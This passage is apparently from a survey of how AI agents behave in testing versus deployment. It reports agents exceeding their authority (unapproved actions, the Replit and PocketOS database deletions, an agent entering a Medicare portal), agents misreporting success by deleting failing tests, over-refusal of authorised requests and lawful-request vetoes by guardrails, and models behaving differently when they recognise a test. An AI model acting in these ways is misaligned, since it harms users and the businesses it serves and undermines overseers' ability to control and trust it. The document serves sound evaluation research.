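When a better model appears to make an agent worse, the drop may be due to chance. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 in existing research agents and found that several specialised ones did worse than with earlier models. On SUPER-Expert, which involves setting up and running research code, Asta Code scored 16.3% with GPT-4.1 and 13.5% with GPT-5, but each score had a margin of error of 9.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. ReAct, a simple general-purpose agent, improved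 much more clearly, from 16.3% with the earlier model o3 to 41.1% with GPT-5. A new model can therefore help some agents much more than others.

Some studies move a skill to another model and compare the result with using no skill. *SkillGen* (2026) found that the skill lowered the score in 30% of 120 such moves, though some of those losses may be due to chance. *WikiSkill* (2026) reports that mathematics skills developed with a small Qwen model raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 33.0% to 67.5%. The paper suggests that general methods carry over well, while workarounds for one model's weaknesses can hurt another model's performance.

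Moving to a weaker model, perhaps to save money, is also risky. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Skill Transfer* that a skill that helps a strong model a lot sometimes makes a weak one perform worse than it would without the skill. They suspect that the strong model fills in steps the skill leaves out.

The fault may also lie in the software that connects the model to its tools. When *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant, switched to a different family of models, the serving software added stray markers to about 3% of tool names in the prompt. The model then made malformed calls, which could easily have looked like a lack of ability.

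To find out whether a new model has made the refund procedure less useful, the shop can run both models with and without the procedure, several times on the same cases. Suppose the old model succeeds 70% of the time without it and 88% with it, while the new model succeeds 80% and 82% of the time. The new model does better without the procedure, but the procedure adds only 2 points instead of 18. The shop should revise the procedure for the new model before switching.

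## Experiments that change what the agent is allowed to do

An agent's authority can differ between test and use even if the procedure, the model and the tools stay the same. The shop's $100 rule determines what the agent is authorised to do, and the billing credential determines what it has permission to do, so there are four possible combinations:

| | The credential permits it | The credential blocks it |
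|---|---|---|
| The shop has authorised it | A $40 refund goes through | A $40 refund fails because the credential can only read orders |
| The shop has not authorised it | An unapproved $4,000 refund goes through unless the agent holds back | The billing tool rejects an unapproved $4,000 refund |

Problems arise when an agent's permissions don't match its authorisation. The live credential may be too narrow for the work, or it may give access to real cards when the shop tested the procedure only on a mock account, where a mistaken $4,000 refund costs nothing.

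The grader can also miss these problems. If it checks only whether the customer got the refund, an agent can skip the approval and still pass. If it checks only whether the agent refused forbidden refunds, an agent that refuses every refund gets a perfect score.

### Tested with broad access, blocked in use

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an agent has less access than in the usual test. The researchers ran 12 models, each in a harness, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each agent tried every task three times with administrator rights and an open network, three times as an ordinary user, and three times under a strict policy that also limited network access and made most of the file system read-only. The agents were not told about the limits and discovered them only when commands failed.

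The strict policy lowered the success rates of all 12 agents by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised their costs by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and the largest rise in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18.0 points under the strict policy, and by 15.3 points when the only restriction was running as an ordinary user. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer, and few agents stopped early.

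Some of the loss was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks require an action that the strict policy forbids. This alone could lower an agent's score by up to 7.9 points. The original graders were also sometimes too rigid. On one task, they failed all 36 attempts under the strict policy, while a corrected grader passed 29.

A refund procedure can reduce wasted attempts by listing what the agent cannot do and whom to contact when the billing tool denies access. The shop will learn it needs these lines only if it tests with the live credential's limits.

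### Acting beyond the user's instructions

To measure overreach, a test has to leave the forbidden action technically possible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AuthorizationBench on this principle in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and for each they wrote a contract containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and the actions the user did not authorise. In one case, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the fix, but breaks the contract by also posting the user's code in a forum reply.

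Variations on the 44 cases brought the total to 286 tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, giving 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. A grader that checked only completion would have passed 6,327 runs, and 1,209 of those (19.1%) included an unauthorised action.

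The 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overreach in ordinary work, because the tasks come from known failures and each puts some pressure on the agent, such as a vague instruction or an urgent item next to the one it should handle. The graders also checked only for the actions listed in the contract, so they would have missed other kinds of overreach.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The rates for particular combinations of model and harness changed by up to six points in either direction, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

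Whether an action would do direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data, also made little difference. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents took the unauthorised action in 17.9% of runs when it would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a gap that could be due to chance. Harmless actions made up 36.6% of overreach in the benchmark, so a test that counted only harmful actions would have missed more than a third of it. An unapproved refund that a supervisor would have granted costs the shop nothing, but it shows that the approval rule isn't working. In 87 other pairs, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a security test alone would have missed most of the problem.

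Studies conflict on whether more capable models overreach more. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found that they do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of their tasks and overreached in 57% of runs, while Llama 4 Maverick completed 27% and overreached in 3%. AuthorizationBench showed no relationship between completion and overreach across its 24 configurations. However, three of its four models completed about 95% of tasks, so there was little variation in completion with which to detect a relationship.

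Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test. They generally included a task only if the tempting shortcut was taken in at least two of eight trial runs, which raises the overreach rates. Their result for Llama 4 Maverick is still a useful warning that an overreach rate should be read alongside a completion rate, because an agent that does very little will rarely overstep.

### How the prompt and the user affect the result

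A tester can make an agent look more careful by spelling out the limits in every prompt. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 scenarios with and without a statement of what the user had consented to, keeping everything else the same. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the scenarios with the statement and in 17.1% without it. For two other models, removing the statement raised the rate by 12 and 17 percentage points.

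In a larger set of scenarios that randomly varied several other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points. Qu and colleagues had picked the 76 scenarios by hand, so the smaller figure is probably closer to the average effect. Either way, the shop's test messages should give no more information than real customers' messages do.

The harness mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which prompts the user before continuing.

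AuthorizationBench also suggests that asking questions helps agents avoid unauthorised actions. Its agents could question a simulated user, and they took an unauthorised action in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But the agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference. The limits may have been easier to notice in the tasks that prompted questions.

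The simulated user was also unusually reliable, because it had a list of the unauthorised actions and was instructed to refuse them every time. Real users are less careful, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

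Anthropic published these figures to support replacing permission requests with an automatic check, and testers might have taken more care with their own code. The form of the question may matter too. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to authority. A supervisor who gets one clear question about a $300 refund might therefore do better than one who must approve every database query, but a test with a perfect simulated supervisor could not show this difference.

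### Pairs that differ only in authority

AuthorizationBench does not show whether an agent would take the same action once the user had authorised it. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 pairs of scenarios. The two scenarios in each pair have the same request, document and tools but differ in one piece of information about authority, so the agent should act in one and refuse in the other.

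In one pair of cases, the user asks the agent to complete the action items in a memo, and the memo asks for a client contact list to be emailed. The memo's author is a verified colleague in one case and an unverified outsider in the other. Other pairs change the permissions of the user's session.

A pair counts as a success only if the agent gets both halves right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignored the authority information and acted at random half the time would pass a quarter of the pairs (0.5 × 0.5).

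Siu and colleagues ran ten models with no authority information, then with labels showing who wrote each document and what the session was allowed to do. They also calculated what would have happened in the labelled runs if perfect software had blocked every unauthorised call. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each outcome.

| Outcome | No authority information | Authority information | Information and perfect blocking |
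|---|---|---|---|
| Acted only when authorised (success) | 5.8 | 49.3 | 62.9 |
| Acted in both halves | 55.2 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Acted in neither half | 34.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Acted only when unauthorised | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0 |

Without the labels, the two halves looked identical to the model, so the 5.8% reflects random variation. The labels greatly reduced unauthorised actions but hardly changed the share of authorised requests that agents completed, which rose from 61.0% to 62.9%.

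Blocking repairs the 13.6% of pairs in which the agent acted in both halves, raising the share of correct pairs from 49.3% to 62.9%. It cannot repair the other 37.1%, in which the agent never took the authorised action, because blocking software cannot supply a call that the agent leaves out. For example, if the agent refuses a $40 refund that the shop allows, the billing tool never receives a request.

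The same arithmetic gives 61.0% for blocking without labels (5.8 + 55.2). With perfect blocking, the labels therefore add only two points on average, though they matter much more for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.9% of authorised requests without labels and 60.0% with them.

Siu and colleagues examined 500 failures on authorised requests. In 22%, the agent refused because the material was sensitive ("this is HR data") without mentioning anyone's rights. In 12%, it claimed that an authorisation was missing when the labels did not show this. The simulation also caused some failures. In the runs with both labels, 15% of failures on authorised requests ended at the five-turn limit, some of them after the agent tried to read a file that the simulation could not supply. Excluding the runs that hit the limit raises completion of authorised requests from 62.9% to 66.7%.

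The models also failed in opposite ways. With the labels, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. A strict limit on the billing credential would prevent many of Grok 4.20's errors but almost none of GPT-5.4's. These runs date from April and May 2026, and newer models may do better on both kinds of request.

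Perfect blocking is realistic for only some rules. A billing tool can easily compare an amount with a limit. But to tell whether a refund request came from the customer or from text in an attached document, the software has to track which content led to the call, and the runtimes that Siu and colleagues examined do not track this.

### Guardrails that veto lawful requests

A guardrail is a check that reviews an agent's proposed action before it runs. Many guardrails are language models, so unlike SudoBench's perfect blocking, they make mistakes. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave guardrails the same proposed operation with different evidence of authority. For example, a refund is allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes the delegation.

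A guardrail can block a forbidden operation without having judged it correctly. In one test, a guardrail using Qwen3.5-9B blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of them were blocked by default because the software could not read the model's answer. Only 10 of 80 lawful operations went through. When Jing and colleagues forced the answers into a valid format, the guardrail still blocked all 80 forbidden operations and let 71 of the lawful ones through. Counting only the forbidden operations blocked would miss this difference between the two versions.

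Adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good. Qwen3.5-27B reviewed 1,215 access requests from public examples and approved one of the 448 forbidden requests. Jing and colleagues then also required approval from GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model. The second reviewer blocked that forbidden request but also vetoed 171 of the 757 lawful requests that the first had approved.

Forbidden requests are probably rarer in most real work than in this test. If they make up 1% of requests, the same rates imply roughly 10,000 additional vetoes of lawful requests for each wrong approval prevented, although a rate based on a single error is very uncertain. In a much more favorable case, Qwen3.5-27B prevented 260 of Qwen3.5-9B's 261 wrong approvals and vetoed only eight additional lawful requests.

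False vetoes can eventually weaken security, because frustrated users may switch the guardrail off or give the agent broader permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues for measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks a control stops.

Changes to a guardrail can cause regressions, just as changes to a procedure can. In one comparison, moving from a simple decision to the fixed format let 13 more lawful requests through but blocked two that had worked before, including a delegated refund. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing a list of lawful requests in advance and rejecting any change that blocks one of them, even if it improves results elsewhere.

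### Testing each case under each kind of authority

Taken together, these experiments support a simple test design. The shop lists every combination of authorisation and permission that it expects in use, then runs each case under each combination in both an allowed and a forbidden version. Here is one case, a customer who asks for a $300 refund:

| Authority in force | Allowed: a supervisor has approved the refund | Forbidden: nobody has approved it |
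|---|---|---|
| Supervisor on duty, credential without a limit | The agent pays | The agent asks and waits |
| No supervisor until Monday, credential without a limit | The agent pays | The agent leaves the request for Monday |
| Supervisor on duty, credential capped at $100 | The agent reports that the billing tool rejected the payment | The agent asks, and does not send three payments of $100 |

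Within each row, the customer, order and wording stay the same, and only the record of approval changes. An agent that refuses all large refunds fails the allowed versions, and one that pays them all fails the forbidden versions. The shop should record which of the four SudoBench outcomes occurred for each pair and report them separately, because wrongly paying a refund requires a different fix from doing nothing.

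Running all 200 cases this way, three times each, would take 3,600 runs instead of 600. Most small refunds do not depend on approval, so the shop could run only cases that do, perhaps 40 of them, which would take 720 runs. Even if the agent handled all 40 forbidden versions correctly under one kind of authority, its true failure rate under that authority could be as high as 7.2%, by the formula for clean results. The shop should test the credential without a limit on more cases than the capped one.

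Some runs should include a temporary tool failure. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents often choose a more powerful tool than the task needs, and do so more often after a tool fails briefly. The shop can make its capped refund tool fail once and check whether the agent switches to an uncapped one. Labelling each tool with its privilege level may help. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), such labels made agents less likely to choose a more powerful tool than they needed, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not.

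Other runs should withdraw an approval while the agent is working. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models this way, with prompts that stated the authorisation rule. When nothing alerted them to the withdrawal, all five usually went ahead with the action, even when they could have checked whether the approval still held. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the models but fewer by the other two.

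It is safer to have the service check the approval when it acts. In a set of software-release tasks, this check blocked all twelve releases whose approval had been withdrawn, while all twelve went through without it. In eleven of the twelve blocked cases, the agent then published to a test site that the instructions named as an authorised fallback. A blocked agent can therefore still do useful work if the procedure gives it a permitted alternative.

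### From simulated workspaces to real organisations

Nearly all of these experiments used invented companies, users and records, and faults in the simulation can change the result. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes four such faults in its own test environment. In one, a search with a misspelled field name returned the whole database instead of the filtered list the agent had asked for. In another, wide searches returned only the fifty most compliant records, so the agent had no opportunity to go beyond what it was allowed to do. No failing test revealed this fault. The researchers found it by looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent. They threw out 51 runs because of the four faults.

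Even a working simulation leaves out some conditions of deployment. Runs in AuthorizationBench stopped after about five minutes or 35 turns, so they could not show overreach that develops over days. Zhang and colleagues also note that mock services cannot reproduce every informal permission in a live organisation. For example, the shop's supervisors may have long allowed staff to refund regular customers up to $150 without asking, though nobody wrote this down. A grader that follows the written policy would count such a refund as overreach.

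Comparisons between conditions probably carry over to new settings better than success rates do. Siu and colleagues repeated SudoBench with 45 pairs in a fictional hospital. Showing the relevant authority information again helped in every group of pairs, but success rates ranged from 39% to 64%, compared with 50% to 52% in the original consulting firm. The shop should expect its rates to differ again.

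Mistakes on a mock account do no damage, whereas Qu and colleagues cite two incidents in which coding agents destroyed live data. The shop can check one difference between its mock and live accounts without running the agent, by using the live credential to try to refund $101 to its own card without approval. If the refund goes through, the live credential does not enforce the $100 rule, regardless of what the tests with a capped credential showed.

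## Surveys and field studies of agents in use

Tests with mock accounts and invented customers show what an agent might do, but measuring how a procedure performs in deployment requires records of real work. Surveys also report what developers know about their own testing. Most of this evidence addresses the gap between testing and deployment only indirectly, because few studies measure the same agent in both.

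### How developers test their agents

Many deployed agents have never had an evaluation like the shop's. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. Fifteen had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Four of the five teams with a benchmark had built it from existing material, such as logs and support tickets.

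Pan and colleagues also surveyed developers and analysed 86 responses about deployed systems. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% (23 people) said that people check the agent's outputs, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. A random sample of 31 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 88% for the first figure, and this sample was not random, since it came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events for agent developers. The survey also covered only systems still in use or on trial, so it would probably miss a company that had withdrawn its agent after bad failures.

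People closely supervise most of these agents. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and about half of the systems serve the company's own employees. A low rate of visible failures is therefore hard to interpret, because people may catch mistakes before they cause harm. If the shop's agent only drafted refunds for a clerk to approve, it could get 12% of them wrong without many customers noticing, but the same procedure would do far more damage without the clerk.

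Some failures also take a long time to detect. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and the team learns of mistakes only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients.

In a smaller survey reported in *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked developers whether they felt confident, after each model update or prompt change, that the new version was better. They invited 50 AI companies affiliated with a startup accelerator, and 27 replied in December 2025 and January 2026. Seventeen companies (63%) had low confidence, two had none and seven had high confidence. Seven of the 27 companies (25.9%) had no explicit evaluation criteria, and only three had a structured test set with automated grading. In 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task.

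These answers measure confidence, not performance. A company may doubt an update that is good, or trust one too much because selection inflated its score. The answer options also seem to have paired high confidence with having an established evaluation system and low confidence with lacking one. If so, the survey can't show that better evaluation makes developers more confident, because respondents could not report the two separately. Nearly half of the invited companies did not reply, possibly for reasons related to how well they test.

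### Tasks taken from companies' own work

Lu and colleagues also built a benchmark from 94 tasks supplied by seven companies. They spent about a month with each company, much of it finding out what the task was. One company said it needed Word documents converted to a data format. In meetings, the researchers learned that the agent would have to work out the phases of a clinical trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to form fields and check the constraints. A test written from the company's first description would have missed most of this work.

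The tasks include screening job applicants, analysing investments, choosing components at the lowest cost and building apps. Lu and colleagues tested six models in four commercial products, covering 14 of the possible combinations. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 out of 100. Opus 4.6 scored 53.45 in Codex, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 in Claude Code but 54.91 in GitHub Copilot.

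The reported uncertainty is too small. Lu and colleagues ran only the best combination more than once. Its three runs had a standard deviation of 1.83 points, which they report as a 95% interval. The correct interval would be about ±4.5 points. Differences of 11 and 15 points between products are probably still real, but the 2.6 points by which Claude Code beat Cursor with the same model could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded many of the tasks and may have favoured its own answers. However, it also led by a wide margin on the procurement tasks, where a program checked the results.

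Lu and colleagues describe the score of 64.41 as showing a gap between research benchmarks and production. A low score on hard tasks doesn't establish such a gap, since the agents worked in a sandbox and nobody measured how they did for the companies' customers. Some of the grading is also debatable. In one task the agent picks six of 24 applicants, and its score depends on how well its picks match the company's interview decisions. Picking at random would score about 25% if the company also chose six. No combination averaged more than 38.91 on the hiring tasks, but two good recruiters might not agree much more often than that.

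The more useful finding for the shop is that several companies raised their requirements during the study as agents improved. A procedure can therefore start failing its users even if the procedure, the tools and the requests stay the same. Lu and colleagues also found that when a procurement task had no solution, most responses gave an invented one instead of reporting the conflict. If every one of the shop's test cases has a correct refund, its evaluation would never reveal this problem.

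### An agent that could not see the live system

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) examines Claude Code's work on eight database incidents at a large technology company, in a system that sends marketing messages to hundreds of thousands of people. The agent made about 3,000 tool calls in 27 sessions over ten days of incidents and the two weeks before them.

On the development copy, the agent could read all the code and run all the tests. In production it could read only some of the logs, and a person had to run its database queries. Five incidents depended on several processes running at once, and the agent's first diagnosis was wrong in all five. Usually the team deployed a fix, saw the problem continue and started again. The agent had everything it needed for the other three incidents, which did not depend on several processes running at once.

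The table shows what Pinto found missing in those five. A lock reserves part of a database for one process, and a deadlock occurs when two processes each wait for a lock that the other holds.

| Incident | Missing access | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| A process waited for a lock held by another part of the same program | A live view of locks | None |
| A lock was not released, and no one checked | A live view of locks | The first guess contradicted a line of the code |
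| Messages went out too slowly | Live throughput figures | The agent tried six other causes before checking a limit in a settings file |
| One process deleted rows that another was about to update | A clear indication of which environment it was in | The agent fixed on an old problem from September |
| A retry after a deadlock discarded unsaved work | The full deadlock report | The agent misunderstood what the retry would undo |

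Pinto concludes that lack of access limited the agent more than its reasoning did. Code shows how processes could collide, but finding the cause of an incident requires evidence of what happened, and a lock may be gone before anyone looks. In the deadlock incident, the application's log cut off the report before the name of the other process. The database server's log had the full report, but the agent couldn't read it. In another incident, the agent had to write a probe and have it deployed to production before it could see the locks.

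Access was missing in five incidents and reasoning failed in four, so the conclusion's ranking of the two depends on a single incident. One of the access gaps is also arguable, because the agent had started in the wrong environment and could switch once someone pointed this out. Pinto directed the agent during the incidents and was the only person who classified them afterward. Nobody reran an incident with better access or a better model. About 79% of the model calls went to an open DeepSeek model that the company preferred for its cost, so a stronger model might have avoided some of the errors.

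Davidovich and colleagues provide better evidence that missing access does harm, because they restricted access experimentally and all 12 of their agents did worse. Pinto's study describes in detail how this happens in real work. The company's tests ran against a local database, which could not reproduce the load that caused these failures.

### A check that tested only refusals

A check can also pass in the live system and still miss what users need. *Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026) describes an application for staff who arrange energy-saving work on people's homes. The first author built it with agents for a training programme at Microsoft, using invented cases. Sign-in worked in an early version. A coordinating agent then directed other agents to build a replacement, and they completed 47 items of work in five days. The checks were passing, but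 the first author could not sign in.

The replacement had passed a check that it rejected requests from people who had not signed in. It lacked the identity settings and staff records that authorised employees needed, so it passed by rejecting everyone. The check should have been paired with a test of whether an authorised employee could sign in and open a case. A grader that looks only for forbidden refunds has the same flaw.

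The case shows that this can happen, but the authors chose it because it had gone wrong. They also note that the surviving records do not show that the passing scores and the failed sign-in came from the same release. They then ran a controlled experiment in which three models each built a small program feature by feature, and only one of 315 runs ended with an earlier feature still broken. The main failures were missing features and mistakes in permissions. So agents do not inevitably break old features as they add new ones, at least in small programs with good tests.

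### Failures that nobody records

Many failures are hard to notice, especially when the agent reports success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170. In one session, an agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format deleted a failing test and then reported the conversion as complete.

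A user who trusted that summary would have recorded a success and reported one if surveyed. The true rate of silent failures could be higher than 2%, because that figure counts only severe cases that a reader can recognise from the trace. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong amount without detecting the error, its trace may contain no false claim to find. Neither source of sessions is a random sample of coding work, so the rate may not hold for other users. Reading traces may also catch fewer failures in newer systems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that tests before release indicate a weakening of several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems.

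The shop could estimate its own rate by having someone check a random sample of refunds that the agent marked as successful. Checking only complaints would miss every customer who received too much money and didn't report it.

### When an agent recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. The agent might recognize the shop's test orders because they all have the same date and customers called "Test User". If it then behaves differently, its score will not predict how it treats real customers. A held-out set doesn't solve this, because new cases from the same source look just as artificial. The difference in behavior is part of T − D, the change between test conditions and deployment.

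Hsu and Arnesen write in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often state that they are in an evaluation and guess at its objective, and occasionally change their behaviour in response. In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn put the rate of such awareness at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These rates don't show that behaviour changed, because a model can recognise a test and act as it would have anyway. They also don't show how well a model tells tests from real work, which would require knowing how often it suspects a test when working with real users.

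Showing a change in behaviour takes an experiment. Hobbhahn also described work at Apollo Research in which removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. A more recent forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), compared two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The post describes its results as tentative, and it tested only the wording that had looked most telling in earlier work.

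Hsu and Arnesen compared safety evaluations with actual use at OpenAI, looking at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable production situations. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that a model behaves well only while someone is testing it.

The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true objective and telling it a false one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. An agent that mistakes the shop's approval test for a speed test might pay a $300 refund immediately, although it would have asked a supervisor in real use.

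This may explain part of the Fable result, because the added line revealed both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so their results could also simply conflict. The OpenAI experiment also does not prove that mistaken objectives cause the whole gap in production. Its test cases were comparable to the real ones but not identical, and if they were harder, the models would have done worse on them anyway.

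### Replaying real requests before release

In June 2026, OpenAI described deployment simulation, a way to make tests more like deployment by building them from production conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* explains that the method starts from recent conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the opening of each one fixed and has the new model respond. OpenAI aims to cover more of what users ask, in realistic proportions, with fewer signs that the model is being tested. It has extended the method to agents that use tools and says the method has already exposed blind spots in traditional evaluations. *How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2026, lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

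The shop could do the same with last month's refund requests. It would need a simulated billing tool, since sending the requests through the live one would pay every customer again. It would also need the order database as it stood when each request arrived, so that later records don't reveal the answers to the agent.

Running the current and new procedures on the same requests would give the shop a comparison group, which the surveys and Pinto's study lack. The requests would still reflect what customers asked of the old system, so if the shop starts selling furniture next month, they would contain nothing about it. Conversations are harder to replay than single requests. If the new agent asks for a photo of the broken kettle and the old one never did, the record contains no reply, and the shop has to invent one.

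## Incident reports and how to find the cause

Replaying last month's refund requests will probably not reveal a disaster, because a single month's records seldom contain one. Most public evidence about disasters comes from incident reports, which often leave the cause uncertain.

### Four incidents

In July 2025, SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. By SaaStr's account, it had not realised that the development and live versions of the app shared one database. SaaStr had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters to change nothing, but the agent still had direct access to the live data. After some queries came back empty, it deleted the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, then wrongly claimed that the data could not be recovered. SaaStr got the data back, and Replit's chief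 executive confirmed the deletion, according to Fortune (2025).

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The agent used Terraform, which builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. To save $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev ignored the agent's advice and put the new site in the same setup as DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. The state file was on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating duplicates.

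Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, then gave it an archive containing the old state file, which listed the whole course platform. The agent started using that file and announced that it would run `terraform destroy`. Grigorev did not object, and the agent ran the command, which deleted everything on the list, including 2.5 years of coursework. Amazon restored the database a day later.

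In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live data and its backups. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway later recovered the data.

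The two companies disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not be limited to particular operations or environments. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the setup process did not make the choice obvious.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal during a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI told the government that the agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent needed no private account or password. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it reached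 individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access occurred.

The agents' authority differed in each case. Replit's agent had permission to change the live database, but nobody had authorised it to use that permission. Grigorev had authorised deletions, but only of the duplicates. The PocketOS agent found a permission that nobody had meant to give it, and the OpenAI agent had no credentials for the files it reached.

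None of these accounts shows that a procedure had passed a relevant test before it failed. SaaStr and Grigorev mention no evaluation of their agents' instructions. OpenAI found the Medicare access while reviewing its training and evaluation activity, so the agent was probably not a released product. In the PocketOS case, Railway's chief executive told Crane, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, which submits destructive operations to a person for review. If the chief executive meant those tests, they covered a different agent from the one that deleted the data.

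### Why incident counts are not failure rates

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events that became public from 2022 to 2026. It merges reports of the same event into one record. Each record has a source with an exact quotation, a permanent identifier, and labels for who acted, what triggered the event, how it became public and whether anyone suffered real harm. A label is "unknown" if the sources don't give the information.

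| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

38% of the records involve real harm. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the figure would fall to 27% without any agent becoming safer.

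Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many times the agent ran. If two refund agents each have ten reported incidents, but one has handled 10,000 requests and the other 10 million, their reported failure rates are one in a thousand and one in a million. The registry does not include the number of runs, and it cannot include incidents that companies kept quiet. It also counts an attack on thousands of people as one record, the same as the loss of one person's files.

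Even comparisons within the registry can mislead, because the mix of record types differs between groups. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 54% of records about fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% of records about assistants. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 autonomous ones. Among failures without an attacker, all four assistant records involve harm, as do 13 of the 16 autonomous ones.

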